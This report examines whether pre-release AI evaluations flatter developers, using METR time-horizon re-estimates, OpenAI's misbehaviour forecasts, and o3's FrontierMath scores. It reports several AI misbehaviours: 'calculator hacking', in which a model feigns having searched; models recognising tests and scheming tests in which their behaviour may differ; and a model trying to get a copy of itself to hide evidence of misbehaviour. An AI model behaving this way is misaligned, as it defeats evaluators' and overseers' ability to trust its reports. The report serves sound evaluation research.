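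In January 2026 METR published new time-horizon estimates for models it had measured before, using a larger set of tasks and different software. METR uses time horizons to judge danger, for example whether a model could automate AI research, so the earlier estimate counts as favouring the developer if the new one is longer.

| Model | Developer | Access for first estimate | First estimate (minutes) | January 2026 estimate (minutes) | Change |
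|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | OpenAI | After release | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | OpenAI | After release | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Unclear | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Probably after release | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | OpenAI | Before release | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Before release | 138 | 214 | +55% |
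| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Probably after release | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The third column is partly inferred. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls its GPT-5 evaluation "pre-deployment" and lists Claude Opus 4 separately, under other evaluations. The log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that METR added o3 on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released it. A measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks, so METR must have started before the release. METR introduced time horizons only in March 2025, long after the two GPT-4 versions came out in 2023.

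The dates are less useful for telling whether METR measured the other models before or after release. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 in the month after its release, but warns that a long time can pass between starting a measurement and publishing it. METR had access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about a week before the February 2025 release and added the model's time horizon in April, so the estimate could have come from before or after release.

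The two models that METR clearly tested before release had the two largest increases. If access made no difference, the chance of those two having the largest increases among the five newer models would be one in ten. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also counted as tested before release, the pre-release group still has the larger average increase, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large three times in ten.

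A third OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, fits the pattern. METR's January table gives a first estimate of 173 minutes, slightly more than the 162 minutes METR originally reported. Wikipedia's *METR* gives a re-measurement of 237 minutes, 37% above the table's first estimate. This does not help separate the possible causes, because all the models with clear early access come from OpenAI and all the newer models in the comparison group come from Anthropic. Anything in the new test that favoured OpenAI's models would produce the same pattern.

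### What changed between the measurements

For the new test, METR added 73 tasks to the old one, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

With the new tasks, METR's time-horizon estimates for the GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%, even though METR had no early access to protect when it made the first estimates. Among the newer models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to GPT-5, those with higher first estimates had larger increases, which suggests that the new tasks mainly raised the estimates for models of middling to high ability. Claude Opus 4.5 is an exception, with the longest horizon but only a small increase.

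METR removed or revised tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring contained errors or models could easily cheat on them. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that leaving out seven problematic tasks raised that model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes and raised GPT-5's by about 28%. If the January revision fixed or removed the same tasks, that would explain about half of the increase in GPT-5's time horizon after the revision.

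METR also reran five models on the original tasks with the new software. This is the closest thing available to a repeat of the early test, because only the software and the date changed.

| Model | First estimate, old software (minutes) | Same tasks, new software (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
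| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

With the tasks held constant, o3's estimated time horizon fell in the rerun. The first estimate had therefore made o3 look more dangerous, whereas softening would have made it look less so. METR also ran o3 on the new tasks with the old software and got an estimate of 116 minutes, so the new tasks explain nearly all of the rise from 94 to 121 minutes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon moved the other way, rising by 34% on identical tasks. However, the 95% confidence intervals are very wide, at 56 to 247 minutes for the first estimate and 71 to 437 minutes for the second. METR added the model to its log on 30 September 2025, the day after Anthropic released it, so METR probably had early access to this model too.

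The software may also have affected some scores. METR compared five models' results task by task and found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software, which apparently elicited slightly better performance from them, but that the other three showed no significant difference. GPT-5, which had the largest increase in January, was not among the five, so the comparison does not establish how much of its increase came from the tasks.

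### Wide intervals and a mistake in the fitting

GPT-5's first estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes, which includes the later estimate of 214 minutes. The later estimates for the other four newer models in the January table also fall within their first intervals. This is only mildly reassuring, because much of the intervals' width comes from uncertainty about which tasks METR happened to choose, and that uncertainty partly cancels when comparing two measurements that share many tasks.

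METR also mistakenly included an extra term in its curve fitting, which made the curves slightly too shallow and lengthened the estimated time horizons of strong models. When METR removed it on 3 March 2026, recent models' estimates fell by up to 20%. The mistake affected both the first estimates and the January ones, so the percentage changes in the first table should be more reliable than the estimates in minutes.

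Comparing an old estimate with a corrected one would be misleading. If the correction reduced GPT-5's January figure by the full 20%, to about 171 minutes, the increase from the uncorrected first estimate of 138 minutes would appear to be 24% instead of 55%.

Other defensible choices can change an estimate by about as much as the increases for o3 and GPT-5, even if the tester is not lenient. When METR fitted other curves to the same data, some shortened the time horizons of recent models by up to 35%. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few AI research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

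METR's repeated measurements therefore provide little evidence of softening. They also could not reveal every kind of softening, because METR's software scores most of these tasks automatically and because METR was the tester both times, so constant leniency would cancel out.

### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model wrote the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or producing hateful content. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

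The method pairs one forecast with one realised rate for each kind of misbehaviour, giving 60 pairs across three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI produced both figures in each pair, so no outside tester could lose access over the results. The pairs therefore show how far pre-release results can err without that pressure, although OpenAI has its own interest in low rates.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved their method and registered new ones on 20 April. By then GPT-5.4 was public, but they did not look at its misbehaviour rates until the following day.

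Across the 60 pairs, the correlation between forecast and realised rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 might have had a forecast of 15 or 6.7. A high correlation does not rule out bias. If every forecast were half the realised rate, the correlation would be 1, but every forecast would err in OpenAI's favour.

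The published tables give both figures for 38 of the 60 pairs, and the rest appear only in charts. Among those 38, the forecasts were too low more often than too high.

| Release | Pairs with both figures | Forecast too low | Forecast too high | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 24 | 13 | 1 |

If the 37 unequal pairs were independent, a one-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.049. But they come from only three models, and errors in one simulation can affect many kinds of misbehaviour at once. For all three models, more forecasts were too low than too high. Counting each model as one observation gives a p-value of 0.125, the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses. The 22 pairs that appear only in charts could also change the count.

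For GPT-5.4, the forecast errors are more lopsided in size than in number. Five forecasts were too low by more than a factor of two, while none was too high by more than a factor of about 1.5. For example, the forecast rate of invented facts was 127 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 322.

The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The previous model did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The rate was forecast to fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4 but rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and about three times the previous model's rate.

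### Why the forecasts were too low

Williams and colleagues looked for the cause by simulating GPT-5.4 again, this time using real conversations with it. This removed any error caused by users asking the new model different things. Most of the largest errors remained, so they must have come from differences between the simulation and the real product. The researchers suspect the cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the software that served customers. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had copied the product perfectly.

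The forecasters missed most of the calculator hacking because their simulation did not copy the product closely enough, not because of softening or a shortage of time. They could have run the same simulation for another month and still missed it. Outside testers probably face the same difficulty when a developer gives them a bare model without all the tools that customers will use.

The realised rates are also imperfect measures. They come from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and they exclude business accounts, programming products and conversations with attached files. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some forecasts that were too low could therefore have been too high if compared with a different fortnight of traffic.

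The researchers reported results that did not favour their own method. Overall, its predictions for GPT-5.4 were not significantly better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It did come closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The researchers also found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They corrected the mistake, which had made their method look better.

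Outside testers could borrow part of this design. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 public conversations from the WildChat collection instead of private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The public conversations date from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on them were still right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better. An independent organisation could publish such forecasts before a release, but to check them it would need misbehaviour rates from real use, which only the developer has.

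### Models that recognise tests

The same study is relevant to a third possible source of flattering results, after softening and unequal effort. A model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it classed as tests were users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

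A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working, so the study also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it had.

| Setting | Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | Model reasons about how others oversee or score it |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming against the developer | 26.8% | 61.9% |
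| Tests for exploiting flaws in scoring | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 0% | 29.1% |

The averages hide large differences between tests. In one scheming test about sabotaging safety work, the model's reasoning mentioned a test in 43.7% of runs, while in several others it never did. An AI monitor judged that this awareness influenced the model's decisions far more in the scheming tests than in real use. This suggests that awareness may have affected the scores, but Williams and colleagues did not rerun the scheming tests with the clues removed, so the effect is unknown.

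If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a pair of results will show the gap only if the later result comes from real use or a more realistic test. Suppose a model breaks rules in 10% of real tasks but in only 4% of those it recognises as tests. An early tester honestly reports 4%. A later tester who uses another recognisable test also gets 4%, so the pair shows no difference even though both results favour the developer. Comparing equally recognisable tests therefore cannot reveal this bias, however many pairs there are.

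Giving testers more time or greater independence would not remove the error that arises when a model detects that it is being tested. A longer test may contain more clues, and an independent tester can still write questions that look like an exam. The error can also go against the developer, because a model that treats the task as a harmless exercise may attack targets it would otherwise leave alone.

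When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. It would worry more if a future model appeared much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot determine whether it has, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

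### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. After the model's release in April 2025, Epoch AI measured about 10%, a difference of about 15 points in OpenAI's favour.

Unequal effort can explain much of the gap between the two results. The earlier tester spent more computing on each problem, which is the reverse of the usual pattern, and extra computing tended to raise FrontierMath scores in the AISI study of token budgets.

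The two results also differ in other ways. OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one it had announced, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. The early figure came from OpenAI itself, so it is not a pre-release tester's result. An investigator who included such figures would find that mathematics scores favour developers. Since early testers' lack of effort should lower those scores, the investigator might then wrongly take this as evidence of softening.

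### Other pre-release testers

None of the earlier examples from AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio adds a matched pair. They concern pre-release versions, models without their usual filters and, in CAISI's case, a single attack rather than a score. Other publications by these organisations may contain usable pairs, but an investigator would have to check them model by model.

Some of METR's early tests also do not qualify. For GPT-4.5, METR received an earlier checkpoint a week before the release, so pairing its result with a later one from the public version would break the rule on model versions. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are too uncertain to use in a pair.

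### The pairs side by side

In this table, a plus sign marks a flattering divergence and a minus sign the opposite.

| Pair | Source | Sign | Quality of match | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, time horizon: 138 then 214 minutes | METR | + | Poor: different tasks and software | Revised tasks |
| o3, time horizon: 94 then 121 minutes | METR | + | Poor: different tasks and software | Revised tasks |
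| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, time horizon: 173 then 237 minutes | METR; Wikipedia | + | Poor: different tasks, second figure from a secondary source | Revised tasks |
| o3, original tasks: 94 then 78 minutes | METR | − | Fair: same tasks, different software | Software or chance |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, original tasks: 122 then 164 minutes | METR | + | Fair: same tasks, different software, early access inferred | Chance or software |
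| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, misbehaviour: 38 pairs | Williams and colleagues | 24 +, 13 −, 1 tie | Not eligible: the developer did both tests | Imperfect simulation |
| o3, FrontierMath: over 25% then about 10% | OpenAI; Epoch AI | + | Not eligible: the developer's own early score | More computing by the developer, different version |
| Mythos Preview, simulated attack: 3 then 6 of 10 | AISI | + | Not eligible: both tests before release | Newer checkpoint or chance |

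The table has more plus signs than minus signs, but the result in each row has a plausible cause other than softening. The table omits Epoch's GPQA comparison, which also relied mostly on developers' own figures.

No pair in the table meets every matching rule. The looser rule, which allows one known mismatch, would admit at most two pairs, those for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on METR's original tasks. The differences in these two pairs are in opposite directions, and two pairs are too few for a sign test.
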